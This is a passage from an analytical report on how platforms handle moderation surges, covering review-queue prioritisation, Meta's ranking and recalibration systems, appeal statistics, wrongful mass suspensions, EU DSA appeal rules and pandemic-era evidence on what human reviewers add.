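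In the simulation closest to an incident, staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000, over 500,000 periods in total. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to staffing and arrival rates.

A second algorithm has to estimate how harmful each type of post is. A common approach, called optimism, treats a little-known type as though its expected loss were as high as the data plausibly allow, so that reviewers see some examples. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail. In their example, the queue of text posts is always longer than the queue of videos, so reviewers never reach a video. Without those reviews, the software can't detect that 95% of the videos are harmful, and it keeps them all up. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for posts whose labels would improve the estimates.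 It holds one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first.

This would be useful in an incident, when the material is often new. The coded phrase from the manifesto example might go into the separate queue because the software has little data on it. But the software would first have to identify the phrase as a new type, and a classifier that gives it a score of 0.2 with high confidence hasn't done so.

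Some of the model's assumptions fit incidents badly. It requires data on how long each type of post lasts. It also treats the harmfulness of each type as fixed, although it lets the number of posts and reviewers vary over time. During an incident, a picture of a particular mosque may go from innocent to part of a call to attack it within a day. The model also assumes that a post does harm at a constant rate, which is unrealistic on a platform where half of a post's engagement comes in the first 24 minutes. Finally, it assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which is the subject of the fifth premise.

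The main idea, that admission should become stricter as the queue grows, probably doesn't depend on those details. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) applies a similar idea to a platform's whole set of measures, adjusting the mix as conditions change. In its simulations, this approach had the lowest overall losses in two scenarios and recovered much better from a sudden shock. Neither paper tested its method on a working platform.

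### First come or most urgent first

Reviewing queued cases in the order they arrive seems fair and is easy to explain, but posts keep getting views while they wait. In the surge with a capacity of 10,000, the average wait over the 48 hours is two hours. At Facebook's half-life of 105 minutes, a post has had 55% of its views by then.

Suppose that one case in ten is urgent because it is severe and spreading quickly, and that reviewers always take urgent cases first.

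| Order | Average wait, urgent cases | Average wait, other cases | Wait for an ordinary case arriving at hour 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Urgent first | Almost none | 2 hours 13 minutes | 4 hours 24 minutes |

If all reviews take equally long, reviewing urgent cases first leaves the total waiting time unchanged. The urgent 10% wait less, and the other 90% each wait 13 minutes longer on average. This seems well worth it, and it requires no extra staff. The gain would be smaller if half of all cases were urgent, as they might be on the night of a riot.

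The order of review also depends on the platform's predictions, which is a problem when the platform is using human reviewers because it doesn't trust its software. If the classifier underrates a new kind of incitement, those posts will be reviewed last. Predicted views are probably safer to use than predicted severity, because they can be based on how quickly a post is spreading, without interpreting its content. Reserving a small share of reviews for randomly chosen cases would also help find cases the predictions miss.

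### How Facebook and Meta rank cases

Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe the system that Meta used to rank cases for review. Its main measure is integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Adding a constant to a post's expected future views before multiplying by severity keeps views from dominating the score. For example, if the constant is 1,000, a terrorist threat with a severity of 50 that will get 20 more views scores 51,000, while an insult with a severity of 1 that will get 30,000 more scores 31,000. Without the constant, the threat would score 1,000 and the insult 30,000, so the insult would be reviewed first.

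Meta ranks cases by how fast their integrity value is changing, rather than by the value alone, because some cases can wait. If review is delayed by an hour, a video that will get 100,000 views spread evenly over a month gets about 139 of them before review, while one that will get 10,000 views in the next hour gets them all. The ranking adapts the cμ rule from queueing theory, which gives priority to the jobs where waiting does the most harm relative to the time they take.

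Makhijani and colleagues warned that the conditions behind the rule don't hold at Facebook. Arrivals and review speeds vary, demand can exceed capacity, and nobody knows how severe a case is until someone reviews it. The rule can still be useful, but its mathematical guarantee doesn't apply, so the company has to test it.

Facebook built QUEST partly for such tests. Live experiments are hard to interpret because one reviewer may serve several queues, so a change to one affects the others. The program replays past jobs with their review times and view counts, along with reviewers' schedules and skills, and lets staff change the queues or the ranking formula. Staff can also increase the number of jobs to imitate an event such as an election, or add 200 hours of work to one queue and see how long it takes to clear.

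One formula tested in QUEST starts with a post's predicted views and multiplies them if the post probably concerns a priority topic:

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Each p is a classifier's probability that the post is about civic matters, health or COVID, and staff choose each weight w. With a weight of 4, a post with 10,000 predicted views and a 90% chance of being civic gets a priority of 36,000, ahead of a cat video with 30,000. In the simulation, that weight increased the share of widely seen posts on these topics that reviewers checked. The increase was at least half of the maximum possible, and overall coverage fell only modestly. A platform could add a temporary topic for an incident and remove it afterwards.

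Another simulation compared two ways of dividing reviewers among groups of queues: always serving the most important group first, or reserving 40% of assignments for a less important group. Strict ranking achieved more when reviewers were scarce, while the reserved share achieved more when they were plentiful. A surge makes reviewers scarce, so this supports switching to a stricter ranking during an incident. However, strict ranking can leave a low-priority queue with no reviews, which is harder to defend if the incident lasts for weeks. The published graphs use simulated data with hidden scales, so they show the direction of these effects but not their likely size at Facebook.

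### Recalibrating the scores

Meta has many risk models, built by different teams, and their scores aren't comparable, so ranking all cases together requires a common scale. A score of 0.8 from one model might correspond to an average severity of 4, and the same score from another to an average of 1.

Avadhanula and colleagues sort each model's scores into ranges and use reviewers' verdicts to estimate how severe a case with a score in each range is likely to be. In this example, the system would multiply the first model's score of 0.8 by 5 and the second model's score of 0.8 by 1.25. Each case then gets the highest of its rescaled scores.

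Only the cases that people review get verdicts, so the system uses a bandit algorithm, which learns by trying options and gives uncertain ones extra chances. It does this by adding a bonus to scores in ranges where it has few verdicts. Lykouris and Weng criticise this approach, known as optimism, and cite Meta's system as an example. The system updates every five minutes and gives older verdicts less weight so that it can follow new trends.

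The most relevant example for incidents is the racist abuse of black England players after the 2021 European Championship final. Some of the abuse used emojis that were harmless in other contexts. Retraining the existing models would have taken too long, so engineers wrote a specialised model to detect those emojis in discussions of football. The bandit algorithm could learn from the first verdicts how reliable the new model was, and reduce its influence once the abuse had subsided. Avadhanula and colleagues report much faster handling of new kinds of abuse since then, but give no figure.

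Meta tested the method from 9 to 20 August 2021 against its previous system, which used one general model for all violations. Reviewers handled 963,908 jobs chosen by the new method and 1,184,526 chosen by the old one. The new method increased integrity value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%) with the same number of reviewers. Meta calculated that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match it. That is about an hour a week for each of the company's 15,000 reviewers, which seems low for a 13% gain, so the estimate may cover only part of the workforce.

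This is better evidence than a simulation, because real reviewers handled real cases. But the interval almost reaches zero, and integrity value depends on Meta's own predictions of future views. The company also removed Dari, Pashto and Urdu from the test midway because of "world events", presumably the Taliban's capture of Kabul on 15 August. That was sensible, but the result therefore excludes the markets where an incident was most clearly under way.

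### Extra reviewers and the languages they read

Extra staff help most if they start early. In the surge, enough extra staff to make 1,000 more decisions an hour would clear the queue by hour 24 if they started at the beginning, by hour 28 if they started at hour 8, and by hour 36 if they started at hour 24. New recruits who need more than two days of training would miss this incident.

A platform therefore has to rely on people who already know the rules and the software. They could work overtime or move from less urgent queues. Facebook also divides reviewers' time between enforcing its rules and labelling examples to train its classifiers, and it could postpone some of the labelling. Postponing all of it would be a mistake if the incident involves new material, because the classifiers would keep missing that material.

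Makhijani and colleagues note that most changes to hiring and training need long-term planning and aren't easy to reverse. Keeping spare capacity for an incident means paying reviewers who are less busy on ordinary days. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a case spends in the system is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of reviewers' time in use. Raising ρ from 96.4% to 99.6% multiplies that time by nine, fairly close to the sevenfold increase in Facebook's simulation. A manager who fills reviewers' remaining idle time therefore loses most of the protection against a surge.

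Total capacity can also be misleading, because a reviewer has to be able to read the post. Suppose the platform's 10,000 decisions an hour include 500 in Romanian, and 450 Romanian cases normally arrive each hour. An incident adds 500 Romanian cases an hour for eight hours. Total arrivals reach only 9,500 an hour, still below capacity, but the Romanian queue grows to 3,600 cases and takes another 72 hours to clear.

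If reviewers who normally work in other languages but also read Romanian can add 100 decisions an hour from the start, the queue clears in about 19 hours instead. A record of every language each reviewer reads, including those not used in their usual queue, could therefore be more useful than a general call for volunteers. Faster review may still be somewhat less accurate, because the available reviewer may not be the one who knows the subject best.

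### X's first quarterly report to Ofcom

In May 2026, Ofcom accepted X's commitment to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content reported through its dedicated UK tool within an average of no more than 24 hours, calculated over three months (Ofcom, 2026). X also promised to review at least 85% of the reports within 48 hours and to send Ofcom data every quarter for a year.

After the attack on the Heaton Park synagogue in Manchester in October 2025, organisations told Ofcom they were seeing large amounts of extreme hatred online. According to The Independent's *Ofcom probing how social media firms remove illegal hate and terror content*, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said there was evidence that illegal material stayed on major platforms after people reported it.

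Ofcom announced on 14 October 2026 that it had received X's first quarterly report. It said the review times were within the agreed limits and seemed better than in evidence from earlier in the year. Ofcom plans to check the figures against its own tests.

Meeting these targets doesn't show that X could cope with a surge. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports a day and reviews each after 10 hours, except on two days of the quarter, when 5,000 arrive each day and wait 100 hours. The average for the quarter is 19 hours, and reviewers handle 90% of the reports within 48 hours. It meets both targets, even though everyone who reported something during the incident waited more than four days. Figures for the worst day of each quarter would be more informative.

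A typical post on Twitter has a half-life of 24 minutes, so even a 24-hour review comes too late to limit its audience, though it can still lead to action against the account. The targets also measure the speed of X's reviews but not their accuracy, so a platform could meet both by quickly deciding to leave everything up. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Ofcom has "ongoing concerns" about how effectively X removes illegal hate and terrorist material.

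## When appeals surge

The review queues described so far mostly hold posts that might do harm. When the platform's own enforcement is at fault, the queue fills with appeals from users, and slow review prolongs the penalties they are appealing. The platform may not realise that its enforcement is the problem, because users also appeal against correct decisions.

### What the appeal figures reveal

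Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts in a month, and 5% of the removals are wrong. Of the 50,000 users whose posts were wrongly removed, 20% appeal. Of the other 950,000 users, 2% also appeal, perhaps because they disagree with the rule or hope for leniency. The platform receives 10,000 + 19,000 = 29,000 appeals. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they reverse 10,000 removals, an overturn rate of about 34%.

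If the error rate doubles to 10%, the two groups send 20,000 and 18,000 appeals. The total rises by only 31%, to 38,000, because most of the original appeals came from people whose posts did break the rules. The overturn rate reaches 53%. (At YouTube, both figures rose in 2020 after it relied more on automated removal.)

Let e be the error rate, a the share of wrongly affected users who appeal, b the share of everyone else who does, and R the overturn rate under perfect review. Then

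R / (1 − R) = (a / b) × e / (1 − e)

In the example, a/b is 10. The same 34% overturn rate would mean an error rate of 2.6% if a/b were 20, or 34% if both groups were equally likely to appeal. Outsiders rarely know this ratio, so they usually can't calculate an error rate from a published overturn rate.

Other changes can also move the figures, sometimes in misleading directions:

| What changes | Appeals | Overturn rate | Wrongly affected users who never appeal |
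|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29,000 | 34% | 40,000 |
| The error rate doubles | 38,000 | 53% | 80,000 |
| The platform removes twice as many posts, equally accurately | 58,000 | 34% | 80,000 |
| News coverage doubles everyone's willingness to appeal | 58,000 | 34% | 30,000 |
| The error rate doubles, and a harder form halves willingness to appeal | 19,000 | 53% | 90,000 |
| The error rate doubles, and reviewers miss half of the mistakes | 38,000 | 26% | 80,000 |

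If the platform makes the appeal form harder to use, appeals can fall by a third while mistakes double. The overturn rate is a better guide to accuracy, but only if reviewers are good at spotting mistakes. If an appeal goes back to the classifier that made the mistake, the overturn rate could stay near zero and make the platform look very accurate.

Neither figure includes users who never appeal. To account for them, the platform can review a random sample of all removals, appealed or not. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 mistakes in the ordinary month and about 100 after the error rate doubled, while chance typically moves the count by only about 7. The sample requires about a thirtieth as many reviews as the 29,000 appeals.

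Meta's High Impact False Positive Override program looks for mistaken enforcement without waiting for an appeal. Meta (2023) reported that it had increased the program's review capacity after tests in ten languages. As the name implies, the program concentrates on high-impact mistakes, so it can't replace a random sample as a measure of the error rate.

A fault in a single rule can also be hard to see in overall figures. Suppose a new rule accounts for 20,000 of the million removals and is wrong 90% of the time, while the other removals keep their 5% error rate. Total appeals rise by 11%, which could be mistaken for a busy month. But reviewers overturn 99% of the 3,640 removals appealed under the new rule. A platform that counts appeals separately for each rule would notice this almost immediately.

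### The suspensions of 2025

Pinterest users began complaining about unexplained account deactivations in April 2025. Social Media Today reported that many of the complaints seemed to involve "anatomy" posts that the company had mistaken for adult material. On 1 May, Pinterest responded that it monitors for violating content and may deactivate accounts that contain it. Meanwhile, IBTimes UK's *Pinterest Mass Ban* reports, people who appealed were getting notices about "a higher volume of requests than usual".

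Pinterest apologised on 13 May, saying that "an internal error led to over-enforcement" (quoted in TechIssuesToday's *Pinterest admits mistake for mass account bans*). It didn't say how many accounts were affected, and *Pinterest finally admits mass bans were a mistake* (Perez, 2025) noted that the company didn't explain the cause either. All Global News' *Pinterest Admits Mass Bans Were a Mistake*, a second-hand account, adds that Pinterest denied any link to its AI systems.

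The company therefore knew about the surge in appeals well before it publicly admitted a mistake. The surge alone didn't prove that the enforcement was wrong, but reviewers could have checked a few hundred of the appeals in a day.

Pinterest told 404 Media that when users appeal, "a human reviews the content" and reactivates it if there was a mistake. The resulting article, *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto Moderation*, also quotes Oreglia, an artist who wins most of her appeals but spends a lot of time on them because the system keeps flagging more of her work. The system once flagged a stock photo of a man holding a gun on a telephone as "self-harm". A reviewer who restores the photo corrects that decision but doesn't fix whatever caused it.

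In June 2025, Facebook began wrongly suspending groups, many of them for pet owners, parents, Pokémon players or fans of mechanical keyboards, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Social Media Today. BBC News' *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem* describes a group for sharing memes about bugs, with more than 680,000 members, that received a notice saying it had broken the rule on "dangerous organizations or individuals". Meta admitted a "technical error", and many administrators were told their groups would be back within 48 hours. The administrator of a group with 3.5 million members said it was back after a few hours.

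Instagram users were complaining about wrongful bans at the same time, but Meta didn't admit to a similar fault there. Some users said Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation. By August, more than 500 people had contacted the BBC about lost accounts, according to *Instagram users angry and confused as Meta overturns yet more account bans* (Fraser, 2025). One man who had taken his case to journalists got his accounts back almost a week after the ban, BBC News reported. Meta declined to comment on his case. A South Korean parliamentary committee chair said the company had acknowledged possible wrongful suspensions in her country.

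The 500 complaints can't show how common the mistakes were, because some of the bans may have been correct and people who contact a broadcaster are unlikely to be typical. In June, Meta said it had seen no evidence of a significant increase in incorrect enforcement more widely, but that could be true even if one rule was failing badly. In the example above, 18,000 wrongful removals raised total appeals by only 11%.

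### Whether appeals reach a person

Similar complaints continued in 2026. In July, Constantin reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often "more AI". The Star's *What happened when Meta used AI to ban accounts* (2026) described the same problem.

Jack Rastorfer, a 19-year-old who films sporting events, lost an Instagram account with nearly 20,000 followers that month because Meta said it had broken the rule on sexualising children. He appealed, saying the account had nothing to do with children, but Meta rejected the appeal. According to PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta* (2026), he could reach only AI assistants. A local television station then reached a person at Meta, and the company admitted the mistake and restored the account. It didn't answer the station's questions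 about the cause.

Jasmine Ault told Canada's CBC News that Meta closed her appeal within minutes, and that she couldn't reach a person even after paying for faster support (TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'*). The speed suggests that software made the decision, but a person could also have rejected the appeal that quickly. Since 2022, Meta has told users whether automation or a person removed their content. The same information about Ault's appeal would show which of them decided it.

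Repeating the original check might not have helped Lauren Anderson. She told the Denver station Denver7 that a hacker had taken over her Facebook account, and she and her husband found evidence that someone had uploaded illegal images through it. If so, a classifier that flagged those images was right about them, and a reviewer who looked only at the images would probably have upheld the ban. To correct the mistake of blaming Anderson, a reviewer would have needed login records showing access from New York, Texas and London. Meta rejected her appeal almost immediately, according to Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism*.

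The Oversight Board first took up permanent bans as a subject in January 2026, at Meta's request. Tech Brew's *Meta’s nuclear option could be getting a rulebook* says the request concerned an Instagram account used to threaten a journalist that didn't have enough strikes for an automatic ban. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that in June the Board expressed "due process concerns" and asked for clearer explanations, better appeals and more human review in serious cases. Board member Michael McConnell wrote that users often can't appeal, or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable".

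HK01's guide *11月再爆IG、FB停權潮！記者實測4步救號 附3大禁忌＋避坑指南* reports that another wave of Instagram suspensions began on 3 November 2026. The Hong Kong reporter who wrote it had earlier lost seven accounts and recovered five. Automated review restored some accounts within minutes after the reporter verified their identity. Paid support gave access to human agents, but they could only pass the case to another team inside Meta. Some "permanently" banned accounts came back without any appeal. Meta may have been reversing a faulty rule in bulk, but users could not tell.

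### Reversing decisions in bulk

If mistakes share a cause, a platform can look for it and undo all its effects. Reviewers then mainly help find the cause. For example, they might check 100 removals made under each rule and discover that 90 of those made under a new rule were wrong.

The platform has three options for handling the faulty rule in the earlier example. For the last one in the table, we assume that an earlier version of the classifier still flags 1,900 of the 2,000 violating posts and 600 of the 18,000 acceptable ones.

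| Approach | Cases people review | Wrongful removals undone | Violating posts restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide each appeal | 3,640 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Reverse all of the rule's decisions | 100 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Restore what the earlier classifier clears, and review the rest | 2,600 | 18,000 | 100 |

Reviewing appeals one by one takes the most work and helps the fewest people. Even if reviewers make no mistakes, 14,400 acceptable posts stay offline because the people who posted them didn't appeal.

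Reversing every decision is better than leaving them all in place unless restoring a violating post does more than nine times as much harm as restoring an acceptable one does good. Reversing them all might be fine for a rule about spam, but it would be reckless for a rule about child sexual abuse, where the platform should first use the earlier classifier and human review to separate violating posts from acceptable ones.

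From late on 14 June 2026, a fault in Meta's age checks marked users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads as under 13 and restricted their accounts. NOWnews' *FB、IG年齡驗證出包！一票名人帳號遭鎖 Meta認錯* reports the Taiwanese digital ministry's estimate that, in Taiwan alone, the fault affected more than 200 accounts of media outlets and public figures, plus several thousand belonging to ordinary users. The ministry asked Meta to find and restore the accounts itself instead of making people appeal.

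At first, Meta asked some of those users to upload identity documents. From 17 June, it automatically restored accounts when it could confirm that the owner was at least 13. UDN's *Threads、IG無預警停權 Meta致歉* reports that Meta apologised and said the vast majority of accounts were working again. People whose age remained in doubt still had to verify it.

Age-check decisions are unusually easy to reverse in bulk. An account opened before June 2013 couldn't belong to a child under 13 in June 2026 unless it had changed owners. Software could therefore clear many accounts without anyone reading a post. There is no such simple test for whether a photo sexualises a child.

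A platform can reverse decisions in bulk only if it has recorded which rule and model version produced each one. It should also delete any strikes users received because of the mistakes, and remove the faulty decisions from the classifier's training data.

Some errors still need individual review because they have little in common. Anderson's ban depended on who was using her account that night, and reversing a classifier's decisions from that day wouldn't identify other hacked users. Human reviewers are probably most useful in a surge if they diagnose common faults first, then use the time this saves to review the remaining cases.

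### What Article 20 requires

EU law gives users some right to human involvement in an appeal. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms other than small ones must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision to remove or demote their content or suspend their account. Users can also complain about a platform's refusal to act on a report. The platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

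The article applies to the complaint and not to the original decision, so software can still suspend an account by itself. It also doesn't define supervision. Three arrangements could plausibly claim to meet it, at very different costs for the 29,000 appeals in the example:

- A person investigates each appeal for ten minutes and decides it. This takes 4,833 hours.
- Software proposes a decision, and a person spends 30 seconds confirming or changing it. This takes 242 hours.
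- Software decides every appeal, and people spend ten minutes on each of a random 2% to check that it works properly. This takes 97 hours.

Under the third arrangement, 98% of users get a decision that no person has looked at. Staff supervise the system, but it is hard to see how those decisions are "not solely" automated. The second arrangement is easier to defend in principle, although a reviewer with 30 seconds to decide may accept whatever the software proposes.

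A surge in appeals makes weak supervision more tempting because it saves more time. If the error rate doubles, the 9,000 extra appeals would add 1,500 hours of work under the first arrangement, 75 under the second and 30 under the third.

Bulk reversal seems compatible with Article 20. If staff find a fault and order the platform to restore everyone affected, a person has made the important decision. Where users never complained, the platform has no complaint to decide. Bulk rejection would be much harder to justify, because the article also requires platforms to handle complaints diligently, and users may have different reasons for complaining.

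The article wouldn't normally have helped Rastorfer, Anderson or Ault, who live in North America. Their experiences are evidence of how Meta handles appeals there, but not evidence that it has broken EU law.

### The Commission and Meta's appeal form

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't explain their appeals or attach supporting evidence, which made the appeals process less effective (EUbusiness). The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had referred dozens of user complaints to the investigation. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its reporting and appeal tools, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

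The case ended in a settlement on 30 November 2026, when the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will be able to write their explanation in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta avoided a possible fine of up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

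The files could help a user in Anderson's position, who could attach the login records. But the commitments described in these reports concern what users can submit, not who reads it. Meta rejected Rastorfer's appeal even though he had explained himself.

The new form may also affect the statistics. Suppose having to write an explanation halves the share of correctly punished users who appeal, from 2% to 1%, and doesn't deter anyone else. In the example, appeals fall from 29,000 to 19,500 and the overturn rate rises from 34% to 51%, with no change in the error rate. An easier form could increase appeals and lower the overturn rate. Comparisons of Meta's figures from before and after the change will need some caution.

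### Outside dispute bodies

Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive under Article 20 and how many decisions they reverse. These figures have all the weaknesses described above, and each company reports on its own review. Article 21 adds an outside check by letting EU users take a dispute, free or for a small fee, to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body's decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with it in good faith.

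Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It could see the content in nearly 3,000 of those cases, and it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them.

| Dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
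| The platform removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended the account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Nearly half of the reviewed cases were about suspected hate speech that platforms had left up, and many of these cases came from campaigning organisations that look for it. The 59% therefore reflects missed violations more than wrongful enforcement. The figure on removed content is more relevant to wrongful enforcement.

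Even an overturn rate of 52% can occur when far fewer than half of all removals are wrong. In the original example, suppose the platform's reviewers correct 8,000 of the 10,000 mistakes that users appeal, and correctly reject the other 19,000 appeals. Then suppose 5% of the 2,000 users who were wrongly turned down go to an outside body, along with 0.5% of the 19,000 who were rightly turned down. That body receives 100 valid appeals and 95 invalid ones, and overturns 51%, although only 5% of the original removals were mistakes. A much higher error rate could produce the same result if a different mix of users appealed.

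The centre's caseload isn't a good measure of trends either. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but in the meantime it had started accepting cases about Instagram and account suspensions.

The outside check is weakest for suspensions. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. Default decisions made up 72% of all its decisions. Counting them as ordinary overturns would raise the overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

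The suspensions the centre did review may be unusual, because they depend on which content the platform could find and chose to send. The centre also doesn't take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Its 35% figure therefore doesn't show whether Meta was right about the Instagram users it accused of child exploitation.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a Berlin dispute settlement body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. That figure includes decisions made because information was missing. The rate was 72.1% in cases with a substantive legal review. Eder, Russo and colleagues work for User Rights and a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success. The paper also reports that User Rights rejected as inadmissible 4,281 of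 the 8,749 cases it received, which is another reason not to apply its overturn rate to moderation as a whole.

Users who win a dispute often see no change. In User Rights' cases, TikTok users got the result they wanted 69% of the time and users of Meta's platforms less than 7%. RTÉ reported that Meta had implemented about half of the decisions against it in Appeals Centre Europe's first report, but this covered only cases where Meta responded. The centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, so an Instagram user can wait two months, win by default because Meta never sent the content, and still be locked out of their account.

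## What human reviewers add, and where they fail

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that reviewers are always right. The fifth premise of the argument for the fallback is the weaker claim that reviewers decide the cases they receive better than the machine would have. Even this can be false, because reviewers who correct a machine's mistakes also overturn some of its correct decisions.

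### When a second decision improves on the first

Let e be the machine's error rate on the cases that go to reviewers, c the share of its errors that they correct, and f the share of its correct decisions that they get wrong. As a share of the reviewed cases,

net gain = e·c − (1 − e)·f

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of the algorithm's errors and wrongly change 8% of its correct decisions. If the algorithm is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, reviewers fix 60 errors and add 72, so the total rises to 112. If it is wrong in 400, they fix 240 and add 48, so the total falls to 208.

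| Machine's error rate on reviewed cases | Errors corrected | New errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 points | 7.6 points | −4.6 points |
| 10% | 6.0 | 7.2 | −1.2 |
| 20% | 12.0 | 6.4 | +5.6 |
| 40% | 24.0 | 4.8 | +19.2 |

The break-even error rate is f/(c + f), or 11.8% here. The same reviewers do more harm than good unless the classifier's error rate on the cases they review is at least this high, so whether review helps depends on which cases the platform sends them. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, having reviewers redo a random selection of its decisions would waste their work, but having them redo the decisions it most likely got wrong could be very valuable.

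An incident raises the algorithm's error rate (e) because the material is new, which favours human review, but it also leaves reviewers less time per case. If the share of errors they correct (c) falls to 45% and the share of correct decisions they wrongly change (f) rises to 12%, the break-even error rate, above which review reduces total errors, rises to 21%. At an error rate of 40%, the gain from review drops from 19.2 percentage points to 10.8.

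The formula counts all errors equally. At an error rate of 10%, review is still worthwhile if the good done by correcting a machine's error is more than 1.2 times the harm done by a new error. That could easily be true if the machine's errors are wrongful bans and the reviewers' errors leave a few rude comments up.

### What happened when the reviewers went home

Platforms don't normally publish c or f, but the pandemic gave outsiders a rough idea of what reviewers contribute. In March 2020, the large platforms did the reverse of a human-review fallback: they sent many of their reviewers home and let software make more of the decisions.

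YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some videos without human review, and warned creators to expect mistaken removals and slower appeals. It also said that some unreviewed videos might not appear in search, on the homepage or in recommendations, which was in effect a recommendation hold caused by a shortage of reviewers.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explains that, with fewer reviewers available, the company let its software remove more videos and accepted more mistakes, especially on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. Limiting enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle would have kept accuracy high but left more violating videos up.

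| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube: appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| YouTube: share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
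| Instagram: action on child nudity and sexual exploitation | About 1 million | 479,000 |

The exact YouTube appeal numbers come from MyJoyOnline. The first-quarter removal figure is less certain. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million, while Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million. YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled fits the lower number.

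Users appealed against just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so the number of appeals doubled mainly because removals did. The success rate of appeals also rose, which implies that reinstatements went from roughly 41,000 to more than 160,000. If users' willingness to appeal and reviewers' accuracy stayed the same, the previous section's formula for overturn rates implies that the odds that a removal was wrong tripled. If users were ten times as likely to appeal a wrong removal as a correct one, the error rate rose from about 3% to 9%.

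Those conditions probably didn't hold exactly, because YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes for most videos removed without human review. Creators whose videos did break the rules therefore had less reason to appeal, which would raise the success rate of appeals even if the software made no more mistakes than before.

Several other changes affect the comparison:

- YouTube's software was deliberately casting a wider net, so the figures combine the loss of reviewers with a lower standard for removal.
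- The first quarter already included about two weeks of the new arrangement. In the last quarter of 2019, users appealed against only 1.9% of removals and won 22% of the time, according to Tubefilter.
- Creators have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals and reinstatements fall in a later quarter than the removal, as Google's *Transparency Report* explains.
- YouTube changed its appeal count in June 2020 to exclude appeals against measures such as age restrictions, which complicates comparisons with older figures.
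- Removals vary a lot anyway. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* gives 8,988,500 for the same quarter of 2019, so the increase over a year was only 27%.

I would put more weight on the success rate than on the number of removals.

 It doubled within one quarter, and a senior reviewer who had not made the original decision judged each appeal.

The software was faster than human reviewers. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* quotes Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, as saying that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. But he also said that machines couldn't be as precise as people, and by September YouTube was bringing more reviewers back.

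YouTube also disclosed that its reviewers clear millions of software-flagged videos in a normal quarter. If that means at least two million, and the company removes about 5.6 million, reviewers clear at least a quarter of the flagged videos they review. If their verdicts are correct, removing everything flagged would have an error rate far above the 11.8% break-even point.

### Facebook in the same months

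Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, wrote that Facebook acted on less suicide and self-injury content because it had fewer reviewers. Action on child nudity and sexual exploitation also fell on Instagram. Facebook relied heavily on human reviewers in these areas, so having fewer of them probably led to more false negatives.

The Instagram figures on suicide and self-injury are the most persuasive. They fell from 1.3 million to about 275,000, then returned to 1.3 million in the third quarter (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*). Facebook's decline is harder to interpret. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reports that the figure was 5 million at the end of 2019, so most of the fall came before the first full quarter without the usual reviewers. Meta's *Corrections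 and adjustments* also lists later revisions to some of the 2020 data.

Facebook's action on hate speech more than doubled, but the company had just expanded its detection software in several languages. The increase is therefore weak evidence of what reviewers add, and it doesn't measure how many of the removals were correct.

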